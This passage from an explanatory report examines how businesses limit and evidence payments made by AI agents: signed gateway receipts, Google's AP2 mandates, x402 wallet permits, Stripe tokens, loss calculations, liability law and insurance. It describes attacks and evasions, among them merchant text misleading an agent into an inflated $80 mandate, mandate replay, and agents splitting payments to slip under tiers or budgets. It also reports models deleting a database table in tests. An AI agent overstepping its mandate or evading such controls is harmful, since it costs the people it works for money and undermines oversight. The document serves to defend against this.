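2. It writes a receipt with the name of the tool, the decision and the time. It can add a hash of the policy and a hash of the previous receipt, which links the receipts in a chain.
3. It puts the receipt in a standard form and signs it with the gateway's private key.
4. An insurer with the matching public key can check the receipt without contacting the gateway.

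A receipt marked "allow" shows that the gateway permitted a refund, but not that Stripe issued it. It may also omit the amount, because Farley's first version bars gateways from including request details, to protect privacy. The newer version adds a separate type of receipt for spending, which includes the amount. A shop that adopts the format should make sure its refund receipts include the amount.

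Farley also sets a sensible rule for claims that a gateway makes about other parties. If a receipt states that a bank confirmed a payment, this counts as independent evidence only if the bank signed the claim itself. The person checking must also have obtained the bank's key from another source and know that the gateway's operator doesn't control that key. A statement from the shop's own gateway that Stripe issued a refund, without Stripe's signature, is therefore not independent evidence of the refund.

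Other gateway designs improve the record, but it is still only the gateway's own account. In *CATP* (2026), the gateway must save its log entry before it releases an action, so a failed save can't leave a released action unrecorded. *CATP* acknowledges, however, that the receipt can't prove the host was honest. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) keeps receipts in a Merkle tree, but the tree's operator can rebuild it with different entries without detection unless someone else has a copy of the old root.

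Two signatures can also come from the same party. In Signet's proxy mode, which works with any unmodified MCP server, the proxy makes both signatures. The result may look like a bilateral record even though the service never signed anything, so an insurer should ask who holds the second key.

An independent witness would be more convincing, as long as it observes the exchange directly. The witness could be a notary in MPC-TLS or a gateway run by an outside company, although the shop would have to route its requests through that company's gateway. According to Figuera, the makers of the Pipelock gateway planned to offer signing by an independent witness but had not released it as of May 2026.

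| Who signs | Who can falsify the record |
|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | Whoever controls the agent's host |
| The shop's gateway | The shop, or an intruder in the gateway |
| An independent witness | The witness, alone or with the shop |
| The service (Sello, TLS-N) | The service, or a thief with its key |
| The agent and the service (Signet) | Only someone with both keys, or the two together |

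For refunds at Stripe, a gateway is the most practical choice because the shop may already use one as a credential broker. The shop can make its receipts more convincing by sending the latest receipt's hash to the insurer every evening. If the receipts are chained, the shop can't later rewrite that day's receipts without the insurer noticing. A compliance profile for signed receipts, published as a draft through the IETF, similarly requires at least one timestamp anchor. Neither measure stops the gateway from signing a false receipt, so the insurer should still compare the receipts with Stripe's records.

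## Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where the service can verify a signature

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Unlike Stripe and AWS, the merchants and payment companies that support AP2 check the buyer's mandate themselves and refuse a purchase outside its limits. AP2 defines no mandate for refunds, so in this section's example the shop's agent has to buy a label printer for at most $200.

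### Open and closed mandates

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card or account. Each type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has chosen a product, and a closed mandate approves a specific order or payment.

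| Mandate | Contents for the printer | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | One printer from a list of models, from either of two merchants | The owner | The merchant |
| Open payment | At most $200, to either merchant | The owner | The credential provider and the payment processor |
| Closed checkout | This printer from this merchant for $180 | The agent | The merchant |
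| Closed payment | $180 to this merchant from this card | The agent | The credential provider and the payment processor |

The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the owner's payment details. A card network may also check the payment mandates. If the owner is present at checkout, they sign the closed mandates directly, so the open ones are unnecessary.

The owner approves mandates on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. The surface may be a wallet app that signs with the owner's credential. It may also belong to the company that makes the agent, in which case the company signs with its own key after the owner agrees, and the merchant has to trust that the company got the owner's agreement.

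AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

### What ties the mandates together

Before the agent can pay, the merchant signs a document *J* that lists the items and the price. Both closed mandates contain its hash, H(*J*). If the merchant later raises the price from $180 to $190, it has to sign a new document *J*′, whose hash doesn't match the one the agent signed.

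The payment companies receive the hash but not the shopping list. AP2 requires randomness in the merchant's signature or the document, so nobody can identify the order by hashing likely orders and comparing the results.

Each open mandate contains the agent's public key. Unlike an API key, which is a bearer credential, a copied mandate can't be used without the matching private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, and the open payment mandate can contain a hash of the open checkout mandate. These hashes prevent the agent from combining the limits from one errand with the payment for another.

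### From the owner's limit to settlement

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the owner, who approves them with a fingerprint and leaves.
2. The agent finds a printer for $180, and the merchant signs the checkout document.
3. The agent signs both closed mandates and sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider.
4. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the amount and the payee with the owner's limits. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for this purchase.
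5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the order against the document it signed and the owner's limits.
6. The merchant passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token is meant for this checkout.
7. The payment goes through the card network, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines it.
8. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt that contains a hash of the closed mandate.

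If a misled agent signs a payment of $2,000, the credential provider compares the amount with the signed limit at step 4 and refuses the payment. Nobody makes that comparison when the agent requests a refund with an ordinary Stripe key. The limit holds even if an intruder controls the agent's host and signing key, because raising it requires a new signature from the trusted surface.

Step 7 is still an ordinary card payment. The credential provider may share the payment mandate with the card network, but AP2 doesn't change how the network or the bank processes the payment. AP2 also leaves the programming interfaces between the companies to other standards, so the merchant may still identify itself to its processor with an API key at step 6. The owner's limit still applies in these steps because the token from step 4 is restricted to this purchase. In effect, the credential provider translates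 the mandate into a limit that the payment system can enforce, much as Red Hat's gateway translates a delegation into AWS permissions.

The mandates and receipts also give an insurer proof of the limit and the action. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how to settle a dispute.

Mandates protect the shop only if somebody checks them. A merchant that doesn't support them can return an error, and AP2 then suggests falling back to a checkout without an agent. But an agent that has the owner's card number could pay there itself, so the shop has to keep ordinary card details away from the agent, just as it does with Stripe keys.

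### Using one mandate twice

A misled agent could present the same open mandate to both merchants at once and buy two printers. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. AP2 relies mainly on the agent to follow this rule, though it otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. It suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that refuses to sign twice, but an intruder who controls that code can bypass the restriction. The credential provider, network and processor may reject a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

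Researchers at eBay had examined this problem in AP2's first version. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, distinguish replay, in which somebody uses a valid mandate again, from a failure of context binding, in which somebody uses it for a different task or merchant. Their remedy is a verifier between the agent and the merchant. Each mandate contains a nonce (a number that works only once) and a hash of its context:

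*H* = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope).

The verifier recomputes *H* from the actual request and rejects any mismatch. It then records the nonce in one indivisible step, as CapLease does with approvals.

In a simulation, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. The comparison system stopped none, but it was bound to fail because Lan and colleagues had built it without either check. Their verifier also rejects a legitimate retry after a lost reply, a case that Stripe's idempotency keys would handle.

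AP2's second version, released in April 2026, fixes the context problem by tying each payment to a merchant's signed checkout. It also has a budget limit for repeated purchases, which requires the checker to add up earlier payments. AP2 doesn't explain how several checkers would share that total.

Companies must also agree on units. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote the $200 limit as 20000 and another read that as dollars, the agent could spend $20,000.

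### A valid signature on the wrong limit

AP2 can enforce only the limit the owner signed, and a model drafts that limit. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes the security of AP2's second version. It divides a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records, and considers five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. It lists who might attack each part and what access they would need. It identifies 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one arrangement.

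Each rating averages a standard severity score for software flaws with a score for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and tool use. The result is multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations that nobody has yet seen in real use. For text that misleads the agent before anyone signs, the calculation is

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

High ratings start at 7.0, so slightly different judgements could change the count of eight. Still, when eight other people scored a sample of the threats, their scores fell in the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases.

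In the main demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. A second model is supposed to catch such differences, but a software update has changed its instructions, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees the higher ceiling described as headroom and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

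No ordinary code compared the mandate with the user's original $50 limit. Aviv and colleagues propose adding that comparison to the trusted surface, which would also show the exact maximum and warn the user if the payee is unrestricted. Merchant text could be used as a source for the price, but never as a reason to raise the limit. Changes to a model's instructions would need the same approval as other software releases.

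The demonstration depends on several failures, including the user approving the wrong limit. But it exposes a weakness in any system where a model drafts the rules and a person reviews them, such as the one South and colleagues proposed. The shop's owner can avoid much of the risk by typing the $200 limit into a form that the model can't edit.

The other four demonstrations involve checks that AP2 leaves to whoever builds the system.

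| What happened | Missing check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent connected to a look-alike service that supported only AP2's first version | Whether the protocol's address matched exactly | Require an exact match and refuse the older version |
| A fraudster's agent reported its own low risk score | Who wrote the risk data | Accept only signed data from an authorised source |
| A credential provider gave one merchant a token belonging to another merchant's customer | Which merchant was asking | Store the merchant's identity with each token and check it |
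| A merchant used tools reserved for the credential provider | What role the caller had | Require a signature over the caller's identity and role |

Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their demonstrations show that these failures are possible, but not how common they would be in practice. They also wrote a scanner for such weaknesses, which found 14 of the 18 they had planted. The four it missed included misleading text in a setup with several cooperating models, much like the one in the camera demonstration.

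### Wallet signatures that allow more than the mandate

AP2 also works with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Agents can pay with them through x402, a Coinbase protocol named after the web's status code for "Payment Required". The server responds to a request with its price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation from its wallet attached. A third party called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to a blockchain.

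For a card payment, the bank that issued a restricted token can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before the money moves. On a blockchain, only the token's contract, a program that controls transfers, checks the payment. It has no access to the mandate and checks only what the wallet signed. Two November 2026 papers from the University of Notre Dame examine the difference.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who lets an agent pay a coffee merchant up to $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a permit, a common kind of authorisation, with the merchant's address, $25 and Friday's date. Every field matches the mandate, but the permit allows more than it appears to.

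| | The mandate | The signed permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive the money | The coffee merchant | Anyone the merchant's key holder chooses |
| Most that can leave | $25 | $25 |
| When it can leave | By Friday | Any time until the owner revokes it |

Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once somebody submits it, the right to take the $25 remains, so someone who steals the merchant's key a month later could send the money anywhere.

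Under the paper's test, such a signature is safe only if the mandate allows every series of transfers that someone holding the signed object could cause. If *A* is the set of series the holder could cause and *M* is the set the mandate allows, the condition is *A* ⊆ *M*. Comparing the displayed fields doesn't establish this, and neither does simulating the expected payment, which tests only one member of *A*.

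The proposed remedy, Closure, is a program in the wallet that works out the recipients, amount, time period, currency and blockchain that a signature would allow, and refuses to sign if any of them goes beyond the mandate. The researchers tested it on 2,130 generated objects. It rejected all 1,680 that allowed a forbidden transfer and accepted the other 450. Simulation accepted 840 of the unsafe objects, and 265 of the 1,680 passed both a check of their fields and expiry date and a check against a list of approved addresses. The researchers created both Closure and the test objects, so these figures don't show how often real wallets sign unsafe permits.

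x402 usually relies on a safer kind of authorisation, which fixes the recipient, amount and time period. It still omits two things that a mandate may specify, according to You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*. It doesn't say who may submit the payment or which order it pays for. Somebody who intercepts a $25 authorisation can't redirect the money, but might be able to claim it as payment for a different $25 order from the same merchant.

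For 98.7% of 26,653 authorisations that people had used with USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on Coinbase's Base network, anyone holding the signature could have submitted it. These signatures are bearer credentials in that sense, though far narrower in scope than an API key. The figure does not measure how often signatures were stolen.

Tying a payment to its order is easy. Each authorisation contains a nonce, which x402 software normally picks at random. If the wallet instead uses a hash of the mandate's terms as the nonce, the merchant can recompute the hash and see which order the payment belongs to.

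Controlling who submits the payment is harder when a separate facilitator submits it for a merchant with an ordinary account. The money then has to pass through another contract that checks the facilitator. One such contract, Mandatelock, rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in the researchers' tests. It used 25% more of the network's paid processing than a transfer that only the recipient can submit. The wallet also shows the contract as the payee instead of the merchant, so the owner needs a trusted program to display the real mandate.

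### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

A payment company can also enforce a limit without reading a mandate, as Stripe does with Shared Payment Tokens. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the buyer's agent creates a token from a stored payment method and sets the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry date. The seller charges the token without receiving the card number.

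Kaliski (2026) demonstrated this for Stripe in *Building safe Payment Infrastructure for the autonomous economy*, using a token limited to $25, one test seller and 30 days. The card behind the token had a higher limit. Stripe refused the seller's attempt to charge $50, and a smaller charge then went through. Stripe didn't need a signed mandate from the buyer because it already had the limit in its own records.

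This is much simpler than AP2, and it protects well against a seller that charges too much or a thief who copies the token. It protects less well against a misled agent, because the agent's side sets the limit. If the shop's agent can create tokens freely, it can create one for $2,000. The shop should therefore have its credential broker create the tokens instead, after checking the mandate.

The tokens don't limit daily totals either. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists a field for the amount the seller has already captured, but each token covers only one seller. An agent with ten $200 tokens, each for a different seller, could spend $2,000. When somebody asked about a weekly budget of $25, Kaliski suggested higher limits and additional tokens but described no budget shared between sellers. The broker would have to track the total across sellers.

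An insurer also gets less evidence from a Stripe token than from AP2. Stripe notifies both sides when the seller uses the token, but the seller has no statement signed by the owner that an outsider could check.

### How far these schemes are in use

AP2 remains closer to a specification than a working payment network. When Aviv and colleagues ran their tests, Google's public code covered only part of the protocol. AP2's own samples use simulated payment companies, and its documentation places purchases that users fully delegate "in the near future". The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, is now continuing work on the specification. UCP, a shopping protocol that can include AP2 mandates, makes them an optional extension that works only if both the merchant and the shopping platform declare support.

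Visa has moved further with agents' payments. In October 2025, it released its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, to help merchants recognise legitimate agents and keep out malicious bots. This doesn't mean merchants are checking mandates, and they still need another way to learn what the owner allowed.

Digital Transactions described purchases by Visa's partners in the United States as closed pilots. On 2 July 2026, Visa announced its first live agent payments on several European merchants' own websites, according to Payment Expert's *Why merchants were a missing link for Visa’s agentic commerce future* (2026). Those payments used Visa Intelligent Commerce, a broader set of services, so they don't show that merchants have adopted the Trusted Agent Protocol.

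In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, a similar scheme that ties card tokens to particular agents. The announcement alone doesn't show how many merchants use it.

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo developed the Machine Payments Protocol, which also uses the web's "Payment Required" status. In a demonstration, Kaliski requested a paid resource, manually approved a one-cent charge and received the resource. Kaliski had no public figures on the number or total value of payments made by agents. Shared Payment Tokens are also at an early stage. Stripe's page labels them a private preview, while *Shared Payment Tokens*, by the billing software company Lago, calls them a public preview.

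x402 has the clearest evidence of real use. In the sample from Base, *Signed but Unbound* attributes 97.8% of the payments it could decode to registered x402 facilitators. But the token contract that carries out these payments checks only the wallet's signature and never receives a mandate.

It is unclear whether any cloud provider accepts a comparable mandate for its own bills. Visa (2026) listed AWS as a pilot partner for a service that connects businesses to agents' payments, but this doesn't mean that a customer can attach a mandate to an AWS account. AP2 would also fit rented machines poorly, because a closed payment mandate needs a fixed amount and a machine's cost depends on how long it runs. If a provider sold prepaid computing, the shop's agent could use a mandate to buy $500 of it, but the provider would then have to stop the machines when the credit ran out.

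## How a deployer decides which remaining risk to accept

Whatever controls the shop chooses, its agent can still cost it money. The owner has to decide whether to accept this residual risk, pay to reduce it, or stop letting the agent issue refunds. To decide, the owner needs to know the expected loss and the worst possible loss.

### Expected loss and worst loss

The expected loss is what the shop would lose per year on average:

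expected loss = *p* × (*L* − *R*),

where *p* is the probability of an incident in a year, *L* is the money that leaves, and *R* is the part the shop gets back. If there is a 10% chance of losing $2,000, and the customer would return $500 of it, the expected loss is $150 a year.

The worst loss equals the smallest cap enforced by someone other than the agent, such as an approval rule at Stripe. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not count, because only the agent enforces it. Without a cap, the worst loss is the rate of loss multiplied by the time needed to detect and stop it, as in the overshoot formula for rented machines. A daily cap only limits the rate, so the shop must multiply it by the number of days before somebody notices.

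The owner can look up a cap in the settings, but *p* is mostly a guess. It depends heavily on the model, as Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark showed, and it can rise suddenly because once one customer finds a message that fools the agent, others can copy it. If the worst loss is *W*, the expected loss from an incident is at most *p* × *W*, so a lower cap helps whatever *p* is. The cap also matters because a small shop may not survive a very large loss, however unlikely it was.

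Expected loss is the better guide for small, frequent mistakes, because the shop can estimate from its own records how often they happen. An agent that wrongly refunds $20 two hundred times a year costs the shop $4,000 without ever reaching a cap.

### The shop's choice between three set-ups

Suppose the owner is considering three setups for refunds. The agent could hold an ordinary restricted key, with no approval rules at Stripe. A broker could hold that key and enforce the mandate's limits of $200 per order and $1,000 a day. Or the shop could keep the broker, add Stripe rules that block refunds above $200 and any further refunds after 20 requests in a day, and check the refunds every evening.

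The calculation uses these assumed figures:

- The shop has $60,000 in payments that it could still refund.
- There is a 10% chance per year that somebody gains control of the agent, by misleading the model or breaking into its machine, and makes it refund as much as possible.
- There is a 1% chance per year that an intruder takes over the broker.
- Customers return 20% of the money.
- The owner reviews refunds once a week in the first two set-ups. Every review catches the problem and stops it at once, before the next day's allowance begins.
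- The broker costs $1,200 a year, and daily reviews cost $600 a year more than weekly ones.

| | Agent holds the key | Broker holds the key | Broker, Stripe's cap and daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if somebody controls the agent | $60,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss if an intruder controls the broker | No broker | $60,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $4,800 | $1,040 | $112 |
| Cost of controls per year | $0 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
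| Expected loss plus controls | $4,800 | $2,240 | $1,912 |
| Worst loss | $60,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 |

With the broker alone, the expected loss is 0.8 × (10% × $7,000 + 1% × $60,000) = $1,040. The broker makes a large loss less likely, but the worst loss stays at $60,000 because an intruder who gets into the broker can use the key without limits. The worst loss falls only when Stripe also enforces a cap.

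If the chance of losing control of the agent is 10%, which is a guess, the set-up with all the controls is the cheapest by a small margin. If the chance is 1%, giving the agent the key is cheapest. It costs $480 a year, against $1,736 for the broker alone and $1,840 for the full set of controls. Giving the agent the key stops being the cheapest choice at about 3.9%, and no shop can tell whether its true figure is 2% or 6%.

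The owner can avoid relying on that guess by first ruling out any set-up whose worst loss the shop could not afford, then choosing the cheapest of the rest. If the shop can afford to lose at most $5,000, only the set-up with Stripe's cap remains, whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

The daily check matters as much as the cap. If nobody checks the refunds while the owner is on holiday for two weeks, an intruder in the broker can take 14 × $4,000 = $56,000, almost as much as with no cap. A program that revokes the key when it finds a refund without an approval would keep the loss near $4,000.

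A cheaper option is to use Stripe's rules and the daily check without a broker. With the same limit of 20 requests a day, the expected loss is $320, and the total cost is $920 a year. Adding the broker reduces the expected loss by only $208, so it saves money only if it costs less than that. It may still be worth the price to a shop that needs the exact limit per order, which Stripe's rules can't enforce. The broker is worth far more at a service that offers no caps.

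### Grading payments by amount

An agent may make thousands of payments, so doing a calculation like this for each one would be impractical. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes grading payments by size instead. A program on a blockchain holds the customer's money in escrow until the agent that did the work proves it has finished, and the size of the payment determines how much proof the system requires.

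| Payment | Evidence required | What the parties accept |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | An authorisation token and a simple receipt, with no need for an MPC-TLS proof | A small risk of disputes, in return for a delay of less than a second |
| $10 to $1,000 | An MPC-TLS proof for every payment | A wait of seconds to minutes |
| Over $1,000 | Proofs from several notaries, or an enclave's attestation as well | A longer wait, with extra signatures or time to raise a challenge |

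Goenka and colleagues report no experiments and do not explain how they chose the thresholds, but a deployer can calculate its own. If a proof costs *c* and saves the whole payment in a fraction *f* of cases, it saves more than it costs on average when the payment exceeds *c*/*f*. If a proof costs 5 cents and settles a dispute over one payment in 200, the threshold is $10. If only one payment in 1,000 leads to such a dispute, the threshold rises to $50.

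If tiers are based on the size of each payment, a dishonest agent could stay in a lower tier by dividing $1,500 into 167 payments of about $9. Goenka and colleagues give no rule for moving a series of small payments into a higher tier. A deployer that uses tiers should base them on the running total paid to each recipient.

TessPay would not yet help with the shop's refunds, because it settles payments on blockchains and leaves connections to Stripe and PayPal for future work. Its escrow also holds the payment for a task until the proof arrives, which protects the payer, but Stripe confirms a refund only after making it.

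### Pricing each action

The amount of a payment is a poor measure of some risks. Deleting a customer's account moves no money but may do more harm than a $200 refund. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method from insurance to put a price on each action, called its reserve. A program between the agent and its tools has a limited budget of reserve and refuses any action whose reserve exceeds what remains. As with a credential broker, the agent has no credentials of its own.

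Suppose the agent asks to refund $500.

1. The program puts the action into one of seven classes according to its effect. Reading data, adding a record and making payments below a set amount are free. Changing data, destroying data, making larger payments and committing to something with an outside party all have a price.
2. It compares the refund with a fixed safe alternative, which for a large payment is a draft that waits for a person's approval. It estimates how much more the shop could lose by going ahead, and adds a margin for error. The result is the reserve.
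3. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the program deducts it and issues a token for this exact refund. Otherwise it creates the draft.
4. Just before the refund, it checks that the action, the policy and the relevant data have not changed.

The program does not put the reserve back when a refund turns out well, so the budget shrinks even if nothing goes wrong.

Chen also proves a limit on total losses. Suppose the chance that action *s* loses more than its reserve is at most α*ₛ*, and the α*ₛ* values add up to at most α. Then the total loss stays within the total reserve with probability at least 1 − α, because the chance that at least one action exceeds its reserve is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. If α = 5% is split equally among 100 actions, each reserve must be large enough to fall short at most once in 2,000 times. A shop would need many comparable past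 actions to confirm that, and Chen leaves testing this condition directly for later work.

Chen tested the method in a simulation of five customer-service cases, including an ordinary return, a suspicious refund and a request to delete an account. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a loss in the simulation, because otherwise the best policy would be to block everything. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the program allowed, with riskier actions weighted more heavily.

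| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

At a budget of 700, the agent could do about as much as under the fixed cap, and the loss was roughly half as large. At 1,000, the budget stopped nothing.

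In another test, three language models each did two clean-up tasks five times on a real database, where a careless clean-up could delete a table still in use or rows that should have stayed. With a budget of 500, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs, though a simple ban on deletions would have done the same. After the first refusal, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced actions on average, which supports the assumption that a misled agent will keep trying.

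With a budget of 6,500, which was enough to allow deleting the table, both OpenAI models deleted it in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. A deployer therefore has to keep the budget below the amount that any single unacceptable action would use.

Chen's first version also had a gap that let an agent split payments. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it, but ten $50 coupons counted as small payments and went through free. In the revised version, the program adds up the payments *E* to each customer over a period and sets the reserve at

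1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50.

The ten coupons now need the same 675 as the single refund, and the program refuses them as a group. That works if it receives all ten requests in advance. If the agent requested the coupons one at a time and the program calculated how much of the budget each one needed as it arrived, seven coupons worth $350 in total would go through before the budget ran out.

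The dollar losses in these tests come from a model Chen constructed, not from losses at real companies. Chen says the refund results are not calibrated for the industry, so the shop should not copy the budgets. The method also does not cover stolen credentials, so an agent that finds another Stripe key can bypass it, just as it could bypass a broker.

### What businesses have agreed to pay

The shop assumes in its calculation that only customers will return any money. The shop can expect little from AWS or Stripe when somebody used a valid key, even if that use broke the mandate.

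The AWS customer agreement (2026) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. The agreement limits most damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services involved, but that limit does not apply to usage fees. So if the agent runs 20 machines for a day, the shop owes the full $14,400.

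Stripe's services agreement similarly lets Stripe rely on any instruction given within the shop's account, and the shop bears losses from unauthorised access unless Stripe's gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct caused them (Stripe, 2025). The agreement counts API keys as account credentials. In its overview of the terms, Stripe says that users are best placed to keep their credentials secure. This reasoning fits a stolen key well but a misled agent less well, because Stripe could also check a limit that the shop gave it.

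Stripe's terms provide no warranty for preview features and limit its total liability for them to $1,000, as far as the law allows. If an approval rule still in preview fails and lets $60,000 in refunds through, the shop will probably bear almost all of the loss. The owner should test the rule with a small refund before counting on it in the calculation.

A business that sends payment orders to its bank, such as those for wire transfers, may have more protection. *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), New York's version of the US rules, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for checking that orders are genuine. An order that passes can bind the customer "whether or not authorized", provided the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

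The bank must also prove that it followed any recorded instruction from the customer restricting which orders it may accept. A business could therefore instruct its bank to refuse any payment above $500 that its agent requests. If the bank received the instruction in time and ignored it, it could not use this rule to hold the business to a $5,000 payment. Such an instruction comes close to giving a mandate legal force at a service that can't verify the mandate's signature. However, the bank need not follow an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the customer, and the business may still be bound under the ordinary law of agency, for instance if the agent appeared to have authority.

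A refund request to Stripe may not count as a payment order to a bank, so the shop should not assume that these rules apply.

Stripe applies Irish law and arbitration in Dublin to businesses in the European Economic Area, but its regional terms do not change the clause on account security. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, generally requires a payment provider to refund a payment that the payer did not authorise. It says that a record of somebody using the payer's credentials does not necessarily prove authorisation, though providers and business customers can agree to drop that rule. The directive does not mention AI agents, so whether a payment outside a mandate is unauthorised may depend on the form of consent that the payer and the provider agreed on.

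### What US law gives consumers

US consumer protections don't cover the shop's business accounts, but they matter to a person who lets an agent pay from a personal account. Regulation E contains the main rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) define an unauthorised transfer as one made by somebody without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

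The eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a consumer's liability to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and generally to $500 after that. A consumer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can also be liable for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adds that a consumer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, does not raise these limits, and a contract cannot take the protection away.

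The protection against unauthorised transfers has an exception that may cover most agents. If the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. This applies even when a family member or co-worker spends more than the consumer allowed. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents mostly large banks, also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

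| What happened | Who probably bears the loss on a US personal bank account |
|---|---|
| A thief stole the login and made a payment | The bank, above the consumer's limit |
| The consumer gave an agent the login, and it misread the request | The consumer |
| The consumer gave an agent the login, and a fraudster's message misled it | Unclear |
| The agent paid after the consumer told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank, above the consumer's limit |

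The misled agent is a hard case because the consumer gave the agent access willingly, but a fraudster caused the payment. Regulation E protects consumers when a fraudster tricks them into revealing a login. It is less clear whether it protects them when the fraudster never obtains the login and only influences the software that has it. The exception also refers to a "person", which an AI agent is not in any ordinary sense. A court might treat the agent as the consumer's tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person who received the login.

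Different rules apply to credit cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorised charges as $50. But a charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin says this arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. The consumer can still dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed.

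These disputes can cost the shop money when its customers use their own agents. If a customer's agent orders the wrong printer, the customer may return it or ask the card issuer to reverse the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such cases to create financial and operational risks for merchants, card issuers and payment processors. The shop should therefore keep a record of what each customer's agent ordered.

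The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster, who worried that the law might not be clear enough about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong. The Consumer Bankers Association wants banks and policymakers to work out first whether existing rules can be adapted, and has not asked for immediate new regulation.

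### Counting on insurance

Insurance would count as part of *R* in the shop's calculation only if the policy covers a payment that the shop's own software made with a valid key. A policy written for theft may not cover this, because nobody steals the key when an agent is misled. The owner should ask the insurer about that case, about any exclusion for AI systems, and about what evidence the insurer would accept, since that evidence determines whether notarised replies or signed receipts are worth paying for.

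Insurance also covers only the part of each loss above the deductible, which the shop pays itself. With a $2,500 deductible, insurance would pay nothing towards the $1,000 loss from a misled agent behind a broker with daily checks, and at most $1,500 towards the $4,000 worst loss. For a shop that gives its agent the key, the same policy could pay $57,500 of a $60,000 loss, if the insurer agreed to cover that set-up. The owner should leave insurance out of *R* until the insurer confirms the cover in writing.
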